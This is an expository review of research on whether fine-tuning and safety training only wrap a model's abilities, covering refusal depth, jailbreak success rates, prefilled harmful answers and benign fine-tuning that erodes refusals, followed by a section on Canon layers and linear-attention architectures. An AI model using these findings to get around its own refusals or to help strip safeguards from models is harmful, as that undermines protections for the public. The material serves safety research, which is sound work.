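- Filtering with mix and match also relabels stories with foreshadowing as stories with a twist.
- Filtering with randomization also adds the word "Twist" to the instructions for stories that have none.

They then reverse fine-tuned each model on stories with twists and compared it with a control pretrained on stories without any. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 model, which was 92% accurate on test stories, judged whether each generated story had a twist.

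| Removal method and learning rate | Before reverse fine-tuning | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, medium | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering, small | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Mix and match, medium | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Mix and match, small | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Randomization, medium | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Randomization, small | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
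| Control, never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Filtering alone left many twists in place, so the first four rows provide little evidence about revival. Only randomization reduced twists to the control's level of 12%. The randomized models recovered faster than the control, reaching 69% and 81% after 300 steps against 44%, but the control had caught up after 3,000 steps.

These percentages are also very noisy. All but one are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from about 16 stories. If so, the difference between 44% and 31% after 30 steps is only two stories. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a small sample of generated stories or on the classifier. For the fine-tuned models, this loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

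Probes on the fine-tuned models' hidden states could still detect whether a story had a twist almost as well as probes on the original model. The drop was very small at the lower learning rate and slightly larger at the higher one. Probes did worse on the control model, which had never seen a twist. Jain and colleagues describe recognizing twists as necessary for modelling such stories, which is plausible, but a model that can recognize a twist may still be unable to write one.

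This evidence leaves the wrapper claim untested at scale. A 91-million-parameter model trained only on children's stories generated by other language models is very different from one trained on the web. For web-trained models, the evidence comes mostly from work on safety training.

### What quick relearning shows

Part of the answer follows from the definition of an ability. If a model has an ability whenever a linear layer can extract the right answer from some layer, then it keeps the ability even if it always answers wrongly and its later layers can't use the information. Suppose fine-tuning left the first three blocks untouched and scrambled the rest beyond repair. A probe on the third block might still find the number of a's, so by this definition the model could still count, though most people would say it couldn't. The definition can also miss abilities, because a model might use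 information that no linear layer can extract.

But the definition doesn't guarantee the result, since the probe's accuracy could have collapsed and did fall in some runs. Pruning and reverse fine-tuning don't depend on the definition, because both measure the model's own answers. Without the probing results, most of the case for wrappers would remain.

A bigger concern is the design of the counting task. When every fine-tuning string is rigged, the easiest way to count b is to count a and add one. A model that takes this shortcut has to keep counting a, so it's unsurprising that the ability survives inside the network. Training on unrigged strings is a fairer test, because the model doesn't need to keep counting a. After this training, models with little practice on b lost more of the ability. Their reverse fine-tuning took longer than after rigged training, the probe was less accurate,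 and the compiled counter shifted its attention towards b. Training the model to give wrong answers partly answers this concern, because the ability came back quickly after that too.

Quick relearning shows that fine-tuning left something useful in the weights, but not how much. The whole ability may be intact behind a small change, or the model may have kept only parts of it, such as recognizing letters and keeping a tally, and rebuilt the rest. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by fine-tuning away two abilities and retraining only one. If the other came back without any examples of its own, something must have been hiding it. If it didn't, the quick relearning would probably come from the leftover parts.

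The difference matters less to someone who has the model's weights and can run a thousand training steps, because that is enough to recover the ability either way. It matters more if people can only send the model prompts. In the imitation jailbreak, using a different symbol brought counting back, but only in models whose pretraining had included enough questions about b.

It's also unclear how far the results extend beyond simple procedures. Jain and colleagues cite a study by Prakash and co-authors as further evidence that fine-tuning leaves abilities unchanged. But Wang, Hu and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, point out that this study used tasks that pretrained models already did well, and they chose mathematical tasks on which fine-tuning brings large gains instead. Stored facts may also behave differently from procedures, so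 a model that can still count after fine-tuning may not have kept its facts. Zucchet and colleagues saw models lose old facts after fine-tuning on new people. This doesn't contradict the wrapper claim, because they measured what the model could still answer, without pruning or probing for what might remain.

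## Whether safety training in large models behaves like a wrapper

Developers train large models to refuse harmful requests, often with the kind of light fine-tuning that left counting intact in the small models. If safety training works the same way, it should change the network only slightly and in a few places. The model should keep the abilities it declines to use, such as explaining how to make a weapon. Later fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data should also weaken the refusals quickly, because a small change is easy to disrupt.

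The prediction about harmless data goes beyond the counting experiments, in which researchers restored an ability by retraining the model on that same ability. A small change could equally be in weights that unrelated training doesn't alter, so the claim that harmless fine-tuning removes refusals needs separate evidence.

### A grammar with safe and unsafe requests

Samyak Jain, who led the counting experiments, extended the laboratory method to refusals a year later. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) observe in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* that a request is usually harmful because of the combination of its task and its subject. Designing a bicycle is harmless, and so is explaining the history of bombs, but designing a bomb is not.

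Their generator imitates this. Each input has a string from a probabilistic grammar, which stands in for "bicycle" or "bomb", and two task symbols, which stand in for "design". Each task symbol represents a fixed substitution that replaces every letter with another, and the model has to apply both substitutions to the string. The researchers split the grammar's hidden symbols into two groups and defined a different set of substitutions as unsafe for each group, so neither the task symbols nor the string alone determines whether an input is safe.

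They pretrained a small transformer on this text, fine-tuned it to follow the instructions, and then trained it to output a single "null" symbol for unsafe inputs. They compared three methods for this last step: supervised fine-tuning on the desired output; direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another; and unlearning, which trains on the desired output while raising the loss on the unwanted one.

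Safety training changes the weight matrix of a feed-forward layer from W to W + ΔW, so the layer computes (W + ΔW)x for an input x. For safe inputs, ΔWx was close to zero. For unsafe inputs, it was much larger and almost perpendicular to anything W could produce. The activations of safe and unsafe inputs therefore formed separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers. DPO and unlearning separated the clusters more than supervised fine-tuning did.

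To test whether ΔW caused the refusals, the researchers replaced W with W + αΔW and varied α. Raising α from 0 to 1 mainly changed how the model responded to unsafe inputs. Raising it above 1 made the model with supervised safety training harder to trick, without hurting its performance on safe inputs. ΔW is thus a small addition that mainly affects unsafe inputs, which is very close to what the wrapper account describes.

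The researchers built inputs that imitate jailbreaks. The successful ones produced activations similar to those of safe inputs, so ΔW had little effect on them and the model processed them as safe. After DPO, the success rate ranged from 31.5% for the weakest kind of jailbreak to 97.2% for the strongest.

Jain and colleagues then compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions on 500 safe and unsafe instructions. They found the same clusters and the same nearly perpendicular change, and concluded that several of their claims transfer directly. In the synthetic experiments, however, ΔW reflects only safety training, because the model had already learned to follow instructions. The difference between a pretrained Llama and its chat version reflects everything Meta did after pretraining, including teaching the model to answer questions. The Llama results therefore support the account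 but don't show that safety training produced the structure.

### Fine-tuning that reuses an existing mechanism

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) traced how a large model performs one task before and after fine-tuning, whereas the Llama comparison looks at the weights. They gave the model descriptions of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q, …", followed by "Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

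The researchers identified the attention heads that Llama-7B uses to answer by replacing the signals between heads with signals from a different input and recording which replacements made the answer worse. They found 72 heads, in four groups. The first gathers information about each box's part of the text, the second detects the position of the right object, the third passes that position on, and the fourth uses it to retrieve the object. The model tracks the object's position in the text, not the box's label. The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, with all other heads disabled.

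| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, the base model's 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations with users | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Fine-tuning on arithmetic improved a skill that the training did not cover, and the fine-tuned models still used the base model's method. When the researchers copied the outputs of the attention heads that fetch the object from a fine-tuned model into the base model, Llama-7B, it did as well as the fine-tuned model.

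But the 72 heads account for less than half of the gain from 66% to 82%. When Prakash and colleagues ran a new search on the arithmetic-tuned models, they found mechanisms of 175 heads, which included all or nearly all of the original 72. The added heads played the same kinds of roles as the original ones. This fits the broad claim that fine-tuning builds on what a model learned in pretraining, but more than doubling the number of heads is not a small, localized change. Fine-tuning also strengthened the skill in this study, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether a suppressed ability stays intact.

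### The first few tokens of a refusal

Refusals tend to begin with the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested chat models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

The researchers then forced the pretrained versions of both models, which had received no safety training, to start their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Pretraining had already taught the models that a sentence with this opening doesn't go on to give instructions, so safety training only needs to make the model start with those words.

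To see whether it does no more than that, Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and pretrained models position by position on harmful answers. At each position they computed

D = Σ p_aligned(v) log [p_aligned(v) / p_base(v)],

where v runs over all possible next tokens. D is zero when the two models make the same prediction. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer was already under way, the aligned models continued it more than half the time.

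The training methods explain much of this. People writing example answers don't write ones that start by helping and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what it would do after one.

D shows that the aligned models still assign much the same probabilities as the pretrained ones to the later parts of a harmful answer, which is strong evidence that the abilities remain. D does not show which layers changed, and a change confined to a few output positions may involve many components of the network.

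Later work suggests that this shallowness comes from common training recipes and can be reduced. Qi and colleagues deepened the effect of safety training by adding examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and measured how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Total suppression was about three times as large as with standard DPO, and average suppression between token positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0. Deeper suppression makes a model more robust, but it doesn't show that the underlying knowledge is gone.

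Models also seem to detect harmful content in their answers long after they have stopped acting on that information. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, inserted them partway through an answer, and trained linear probes on the hidden states at those tokens. The probes separated harmful from harmless answers better as the answers grew longer. Hidden states at ordinary words in the answer gave a much weaker signal. As in the counting experiments, a probe could find information that the model's output did not reflect.

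### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Companies and individual developers routinely fine-tune released chat models on their own data. The counting experiments left open whether a quickly relearned ability was intact all along or rebuilt from parts, and this kind of fine-tuning helps answer that if it weakens refusals. Harmless data contain no examples of the forbidden ability, so a model that starts answering harmful requests after fine-tuning on such data must be using abilities it already had.

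Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested this on 150 fine-tuned checkpoints of Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They trained with LoRA for five passes through Dolly or Alpaca, two general question-and-answer datasets, without any safety-related questions. They then gave each checkpoint the 440 unsafe requests of SORRY-Bench and had another model judge whether it complied. Compliance rose substantially for every combination of model and dataset, and further passes kept it high or raised it more.

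After four passes through Dolly, Llama-3.2-1B complied with between 73% and 82% of requests, depending only on the random seed. A single run therefore can't show whether one fine-tuning method preserves refusals slightly better than another.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the same questions from both collections, but with answers the model had generated itself. Compliance rose far less, and after one pass through the Dolly questions it was lower than before. So new content or a new style of answer, rather than fine-tuning itself, removes refusals. This may be because a model's own answers already have a low loss and so cause only small updates to its weights.

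Models can also comply without producing much harmful content. Fraser and colleagues scored the toxicity of answers to requests for hate speech. Mistral's answers became more toxic after fine-tuning, while Llama's hardly changed on average, and some that the judge counted as compliance were essentially harmless.

Three of the same researchers reported a more mixed result a year later. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that safety should be measured at the checkpoint that does the new task best, because that is the one a developer picks. They fine-tuned four chat models on tasks with checkable answers and gave each one 1,840 unsafe requests. The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, classified as harmful.

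| Chat model | Before fine-tuning | After school mathematics | After science questions with reasoning | After one-letter answers | After yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Most of the changes are a few points in either direction, and Qwen 3 4B, which started out far less safe than the others, usually improved. The two very high numbers are largely measurement errors. After training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models often replied to harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, which was not built for such answers, classified many of them as unsafe, although they were incoherent rather than harmful.

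The measured change in safety also depended on which prompts were used. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than before on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of clearly malicious prompts from BeaverTails. For the models fine-tuned on Alpaca, the researchers also compared Llama Guard with the SORRY-Bench judge that Fraser and colleagues had used, which counts compliance. For Llama 3.2 1B, the two judges often gave conflicting results on whether the model was getting safer or less safe.

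Vishnubhotla and colleagues also saw harmfulness rise during the first one or two passes through the data and then often fall again. If mathematics training had removed a thin layer of refusals, more mathematics training shouldn't restore it. The fine-tuning may instead have disrupted the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it, and the link may have recovered as the updates became smaller. The researchers say the mechanism is unclear.

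Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals quickly, but it does not do so reliably, so this part of the wrapper claim is only partly confirmed. The evidence covers models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the result for any one model depends on its training data, the list of requests and the judge.

It is better established that the abilities remain after safety training. Mistral-7B complied with harmful requests after training on data that contained no harmful requests, and the aligned models that Qi and colleagues tested continued harmful answers that had already been started. These results confirm that the abilities remain in chat models of about 7 billion parameters, although neither study checked whether the harmful answers were correct or useful.

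### Whether the cost is avoidable

Two groups disagree about whether a developer has to trade safety for a better fine-tuned model. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, give a mathematical account. If fine-tuning keeps the weights within a distance ε of an aligned model, then

safety gap after fine-tuning ≤ safety gap before + L × ε,

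where L measures how sharply the safety loss can change near the aligned model. A thin wrapper would correspond to a large L, meaning that a small step can do a lot of damage, while a small ε leaves little room to learn the new task.

The inequality is an upper limit on the damage, so it doesn't show that damage must occur. The paper's experiments on Llama-2-7B are also weak evidence about refusals, because they measure "safety" as the loss on a general set of instructions and answers and include no harmful requests.

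Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, did measure harmful answers. Their training loss is a weighted sum,

loss = (1 − β) × task loss + β × distance from the original model's predictions,

and β increases when a classifier rates a batch of training examples as risky. They tested five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on openly harmful training data. Ordinary fine-tuning took the share of harmful answers from under 9% to about 97%, while their method kept it between 1.7% and 9.1% and largely preserved performance on ordinary tasks. They conclude that the trade-off is a product of training methods that treat all examples alike.

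Their result shows that a cooperative developer can avoid most of the loss. It offers no protection when someone with the weights trains without the penalty, which is when the wrapper account matters most.

### Looking for safety in the weights

If safety training adds a separate, localized change, a developer should be able to find it and protect it during later training. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers subtracted each pretrained model's weights from those of its aligned version and extracted the main directions of the difference. They did the same for pretrained models that they had fine-tuned only on safe answers, to separate safety from general training in following instructions.

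They then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and split each update Δ into PΔ, which lies along the main alignment directions, and (I − P)Δ, which is perpendicular to them. If those directions were specific to safety, updates from harmful answers should overlap with them differently than updates from mathematics do.

Updates from mathematics training and from harmful training had the same share of their size along the alignment directions. Keeping only that part preserved more of both the mathematical gain and the harm than keeping an equally large random part. In a test imitating contaminated data, with one harmful example for every four mathematics problems, removing the alignment directions reduced harmfulness about as much as removing random ones but lowered mathematical accuracy more. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions are simply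 the ones along which any training changes the model's behaviour most.

A defence called SafeLoRA depends on the opposite assumption. It takes the difference between the aligned and pretrained weights as a reference direction and moves fine-tuning updates back towards it when they stray too far. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested it on their four models. For Llama 3.1 8B after mathematics training, the safest version cut harmful answers from 6.9% with ordinary fine-tuning to 2.5%, but accuracy fell from 68.5% to 49.7%. A version chosen for accuracy scored 67.8% and still cut harmful answers to 3.2%. SafeLoRA made Qwen 3 4B safer and more accurate on mathematics, but in one configuration it made Qwen 3 8B worse in both respects on science questions. If the alignment directions held only safety, the results should be more uniform.

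Ponkshe and colleagues also report that harmful and harmless prompts produce overlapping activations. This seems to contradict the clusters in the Llama models and a result of Goel and colleagues, who trained linear probes on the model's hidden states from before it wrote anything. The probes predicted whether a prompt would lead to a harmful answer with a score above 0.9, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

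Harmful and harmless prompts can have overlapping subspaces and still be separable by a probe. Suppose both groups vary widely along the same fifty directions and differ by a small, constant shift along one more. Their main directions then overlap almost completely, yet a probe that reads the extra direction can separate the groups every time. A test for overlapping subspaces can miss this signal, and a probe can find it without showing that the model stores safety separately.

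Results from models of 1 to 8 billion parameters therefore partly confirm that safety training makes a small, localized change. The change acts mostly on harmful inputs and on the first tokens of the answer. But it shares its directions in weight space with useful learning, so it is not a separate module that a developer could lock or an attacker could cleanly remove.

### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

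If safety training leaves abilities in place, a developer can instead try to keep the model from acquiring them. The control models in the laboratory studies, which had never learned the ability in question, offer a small-scale comparison. They learned it within a few thousand steps, though more slowly than most models that had only stopped using it. So leaving an ability out delayed it but didn't prevent it, at least for abilities that were easy to learn.

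The best-known test in a larger model is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on a corpus filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated abilities. They still lacked the removed knowledge after up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of later training on text about the subject. The paper reports that safeguards added after pretraining lasted less than a tenth as long.

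The wrapper account predicts this contrast. Refusals can weaken after a little harmless training because the model still has the underlying knowledge. A model that lacks the knowledge has to learn it, which takes many encounters with each fact. The difference between 10,000 steps here and a few thousand in the laboratory probably also reflects the subject, since specialist knowledge consists of many separate facts while counting is one short procedure.

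Filtering also has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, such as in a search result, so filtering helps less when a model has web access. It also suits knowledge that forms a recognizable, separable subject. A developer can remove papers about particular pathogens, but can hardly remove everything that helps with writing malware without also removing much of what makes a model good at programming. Filtering's advantage over refusal training is partly confirmed, for one subject at one model size.

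### Long reinforcement learning

All of these experiments use fairly short fine-tuning, as the laboratory did. Reasoning models also go through long reinforcement learning that rewards them for solving problems. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tracks refusals through this process in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. The model's Instruct branch answers directly, and its Think branch reasons first. The table shows the percentage of final answers judged unsafe on two sets of harmful requests.

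| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining and mid-training | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 15.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the drop in the unsafe rate, and the later stages mostly reversed a little of it. DPO, which came between the two stages in the table, raised the unsafe rate in both branches. If refusals were a thin layer that any further training wears away, one might expect the later stages to bring the unsafe rate back near its starting level, but it stayed far below that level. Latif and colleagues warn against a causal reading because the branches differ in their data and objectives. Some stages may also have included safety examples,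 which would have kept refusals in place.

Another family of Olmo 3 models was trained with reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% for a model trained to follow precise instructions to 55.7% for one trained on general tasks. The model trained on mathematics reached 35.1%, close to its starting rate of 39.0%. So reinforcement learning can lower or raise the rate of harmful answers, depending on what it rewards.

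Reasoning can also change a model's answers without any change to its weights. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen 3, which has a switch for written reasoning, and found that turning it on raised the rate of unsafe final answers at every size. The rate rose from 47.1% to 52.8% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the largest (8 billion), although the last difference was too small to rule out chance. Refusal training that mainly shapes the opening of an answer may be less effective when the model writes out its reasoning first.

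The same researchers restored refusals in VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, by training it on only 30 different prompts and rewarding it for refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. The model became much safer and kept most of its mathematical accuracy. It had presumably never lost the ability to recognize a harmful request, so this recovery also fits the wrapper account, but it is a single case study.

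None of this tests the wrapper claim for abilities that reinforcement learning itself produces. The counting experiments applied a light update to a model that had already learned the ability in pretraining. The claim may still hold if reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. But one side of the sharpening dispute argues that reinforcement learning can build new abilities. In that case, there would be no older version underneath to return to, and a later safety stage would have to suppress an ability that long training had only just built. Large updates also broke abilities in the laboratory, so extended training could just as well destroy an ability as hide it.

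The claim is untested for this kind of training. Researchers could test it directly by running the same reinforcement learning twice from one safety-trained checkpoint, once with safety examples mixed in and once without. At regular intervals, they would measure how often the model refuses and how well it could perform the tasks it refuses.

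## Predicting which architectures win at scale

Researchers can also use synthetic tasks to compare network designs, by training each design on the same generated text and seeing which learns a skill soonest. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu did this with five tasks and networks of up to about 100 million parameters. Part 4.2 then tested whether the resulting ranking was correct, using 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters trained on web text. Few laboratory findings about language models have been followed up so directly.

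### Five tasks

Allen-Zhu chose the tasks by four criteria. A task must need many layers. Even a very shallow network can copy text, so copying can't separate good designs from bad ones. The model must answer without writing intermediate steps. A model that reasons 4 steps silently and writes out 8 such stages covers 32 steps, but in his view only the 4 silent steps reflect the architecture. Tasks should not test the model on inputs longer than those in training, because results on longer inputs vary a lot with the random seed. The skill should be widely useful and not something a program does better, such as adding ten-digit numbers.

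| Task | Skill | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Reasoning depth | Follow a chain of up to 16 links through a shuffled list |
| Brevo | Reasoning breadth | List everything a given item depends on, directly or indirectly, with each item after the ones it needs |
| Capo | Knowledge capacity | Store facts from invented biographies after 100 exposures each |
| Mano | Knowledge manipulation | Work out nested arithmetic modulo 23 using memorized tables |
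| Lano | Language structure | Write strings that obey an ambiguous invented grammar |

Capo reuses the biographies from earlier parts of the series, Lano reuses the grammars, and Brevo uses the dependency graphs of the word problems without the words or arithmetic. Mano uses expressions such as "+ × 5 7 − 2 9", which means (5 × 7) + (2 − 9) = 28. The model must give the result modulo 23, which is 5, without writing intermediate steps.

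For Depo, the program arranges some names in a ring, splits the ring into pairs of neighbours and shuffles the pairs. With five names, the ring might be A → D → B → E → C → A, and the model would read

B E, C A, A D, E C, D B.

A question might ask which name comes three places after A. The model has to find the pairs A D, D B and B E, and answer E without first writing D or B. Real items have up to 375 names and ask about names up to 8 places ahead. A harder version goes up to 16 places and spells each name with 5 to 7 tokens from a tiny vocabulary, so the model must also work out where one name ends and the next begins.

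All the designs train on the same data for the same number of steps, so a low score means that a design learned slowly. It might still learn the skill with more training.

### Attention and linear models

A transformer's attention keeps a record of every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. Linear models compress the text into a fixed-size memory, which keeps the computation per token constant. Allen-Zhu tested three of them: gated linear attention (GLA), Gated DeltaNet (GDN) and Mamba2.

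GLA's memory is a matrix S. For each token, the model computes a key k, under which it files the new entry, a value v, which holds the content, and a decay α, which fades older entries. The update is

S_t = S_{t−1} Diag(α_t) + v_t k_tᵀ,

and the model looks something up by multiplying S by a query. GDN first checks what the memory already returns for the key and writes only a correction:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − α_t S_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ,

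where β_t, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly it writes. Suppose a text places a person in Boston and later in Denver, and the model files both under the same key of length 1, with α and β equal to 1. Looking up that key in GLA returns the vector for Boston plus the vector for Denver. In GDN it returns Denver alone, because the correction cancels the old entry. Mamba2 belongs to another family, the state-space models, and has a more elaborate rule for what to keep.

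### Canon layers

When a text has the form [A] [B] … [A] [?] and the right continuation is [B], the second [A] can't get the answer from the first [A] directly. Attention only looks backwards, so the first [A] holds no information about the [B] that follows it. A transformer normally solves this with two attention layers. An earlier layer copies [A] into the vector of the neighbouring [B], and a later layer lets the second [A] find that vector and read off [B]. The copying layer searches the whole text to move information by a single position, which Allen-Zhu compares to shooting a bird with a cannon.

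A Canon layer makes the short move directly. It replaces each token's hidden state h_t with

h′_t = w₀ ⊙ h_t + w₁ ⊙ h_{t−1} + w₂ ⊙ h_{t−2} + w₃ ⊙ h_{t−3},

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and training sets the four weight vectors w. In practice, he adds this mixture to the original h_t. The name comes from the musical canon, in which a melody returns after a delay. Canon layers can go at four points in each block: before attention, inside it, before the feed-forward layer and inside that. At 8 billion parameters, all four together add 0.07% to the model's size. When he trained one-layer transformers to copy 500 tokens, the ordinary one needed hidden states of 128 numbers, while one with Canon layers managed with 16.

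Such local mixtures, generally called short convolutions, are older than Canon layers. GLA's published code offers one as an option, and GDN and Mamba2 include one by default. Allen-Zhu credits earlier designs with the idea. His contribution was to add the mixture to the original state instead of replacing that state, place it outside attention as well, and measure its effect separately.

### Results below 100 million parameters

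Canon layers helped ordinary transformers on all five tasks, most of all on Depo. After training on chains of up to 8 links, the ordinary transformer scored near zero on chains of 4, while the one with Canon layers got more than half of the 8-link questions right. On the harder version of Depo, the ordinary transformer failed completely, while the one with Canon layers reached high accuracy at 16 links. The gains on the other tasks were smaller. On Brevo, a 12-layer model's accuracy on the largest graphs rose from 53% to 65%, and on Mano the models could handle expressions about 30% longer.

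Canon layers let models reason two to four times as deep, which is too large a gain to come from saving one attention layer. Allen-Zhu attributes it to the way networks learn. A model masters one-link questions, then two-link questions, then three, and so on. He says that new layers trained on top of a frozen three-link network can't learn a fourth link, because the frozen layers have discarded details the fourth link needs. The lower layers therefore have to keep adjusting while the upper ones learn. In a language model, the training signal for those adjustments must also reach earlier tokens, and Canon layers give it a short route at every layer.

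Some of Allen-Zhu's experiments fit this account. In certain settings, Canon layers did not help with one-link questions but greatly improved results on longer chains. Putting them only in the first block, where they can join the pieces of multi-token names, recovered only a small fraction of the gain. None of these experiments isolates the training signal, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. Allen-Zhu also stresses that his claim is about how fast models learn, and he expects an ordinary transformer to reach similar accuracy with unlimited training.

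GLA without any convolution was the weakest linear model. Adding Canon layers raised it from one link to four, and it then matched or beat Mamba2 on most tasks. Without its built-in convolution, Mamba2 fell to GLA's level. Allen-Zhu concludes that much of what later linear designs gained over GLA may come from mixing neighbouring tokens, and little from their more elaborate memories.

Once every design had Canon layers, transformers followed chains of 8 links in the easier version of Depo and 16 in the harder one, while the linear models managed only 4 in both. Lack of memory doesn't explain the difference, since an item in the harder version contains fewer than 1,700 bits of information and Mamba2's memory holds about 1.2 million numbers. But the linear models struggled to reach 99% accuracy even on one or two links, and such errors compound. If a model gets each link right 95% of the time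 and errors are independent, it gets a chain of 4 right 81% of the time and a chain of 16 only 44%.

Writing out the steps would not remove this weakness, because it turns a long chain into many one-link lookups, and the linear models are less reliable at those too.

### Almost nothing at academic scale

Allen-Zhu next compared the designs at academic scale, training 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of ordinary web text. Adding Canon layers to a standard transformer generally improved its scores by less than the difference between two random seeds. Most linear models with Canon layers also scored about the same as one another.

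Experiments at academic scale can reveal a seriously flawed design, but they can't reliably distinguish between good ones. Canon layers greatly improved GLA without a built-in convolution and transformers without positional encoding, the component that gives attention information about the distance between tokens. Linear models already lagged behind transformers at finding a birth year stated in the prompt, even with fewer than 500 tokens of other text around it.

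### The 64 large runs

Sixteen of the large runs compare Llama-type transformers with and without Canon layers, and 48 do the same for GLA, GDN and Mamba2. These three linear models keep their built-in convolutions in every run, so their gains from Canon layers are in addition to the local mixing the convolutions already provide. Each model trained on one trillion tokens from Nemotron-CC, a rewritten web corpus, except for some 1.3-billion-parameter transformers that trained on two trillion. Because a single 8-billion-parameter run took about 40,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $100,000, Allen-Zhu trained each configuration only at its two or three best learning rates and did not repeat seeds.

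He also gave the three linear models the same memory size and the same division of parameters between the recurrent layer, which updates the memory, and the feed-forward layer. Their published forms differ in both. For Mamba2, this meant replacing half of its recurrent layers with feed-forward ones, so the results concern a modified Mamba2. He fed all three models identical batches in the same order.

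In GLA and GDN, he changed the output gate, which rescales what the recurrent layer produces. The gate's matrix G took up a third of that layer's parameters, or 1.07 billion in an 8-billion-parameter model. He replaced G with the product of two thin rank-16 matrices, which together have 6.55 million parameters, and used the saved parameters elsewhere in the layer. He expected the gate to learn only simple rescaling, for which a low-rank matrix should be enough. The GLA and GDN results below are for these improved versions, which he calls GLA5 and GDN2.

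The scores are averages over 13 standard benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, for models trained on a trillion tokens. Each cell gives the score without added Canon layers, then the score with them.

| Design | 1.3 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 57.7 → 58.9 | 62.3 → 63.8 | 66.9 → 67.7 |
| GLA | 56.9 → 59.7 | 63.0 → 64.2 | 67.6 → 68.0 |
| GDN | 58.0 → 59.4 | 63.7 → 64.2 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
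| Mamba2 | 58.1 → 58.1 | 62.4 → 63.6 | 67.3 → 67.2 |

For transformers, the gain is small but very consistent. The Canon version won all eight comparisons at matched size, token count and learning rate, and the worst Canon run beat the best ordinary run in every setting. If Canon layers made no difference and the comparisons were independent, Canon would win all eight by chance about once in 256 tries. They aren't fully independent, since all the runs share a seed, but a consistent gain is much harder to attribute to luck than a single one-point difference.

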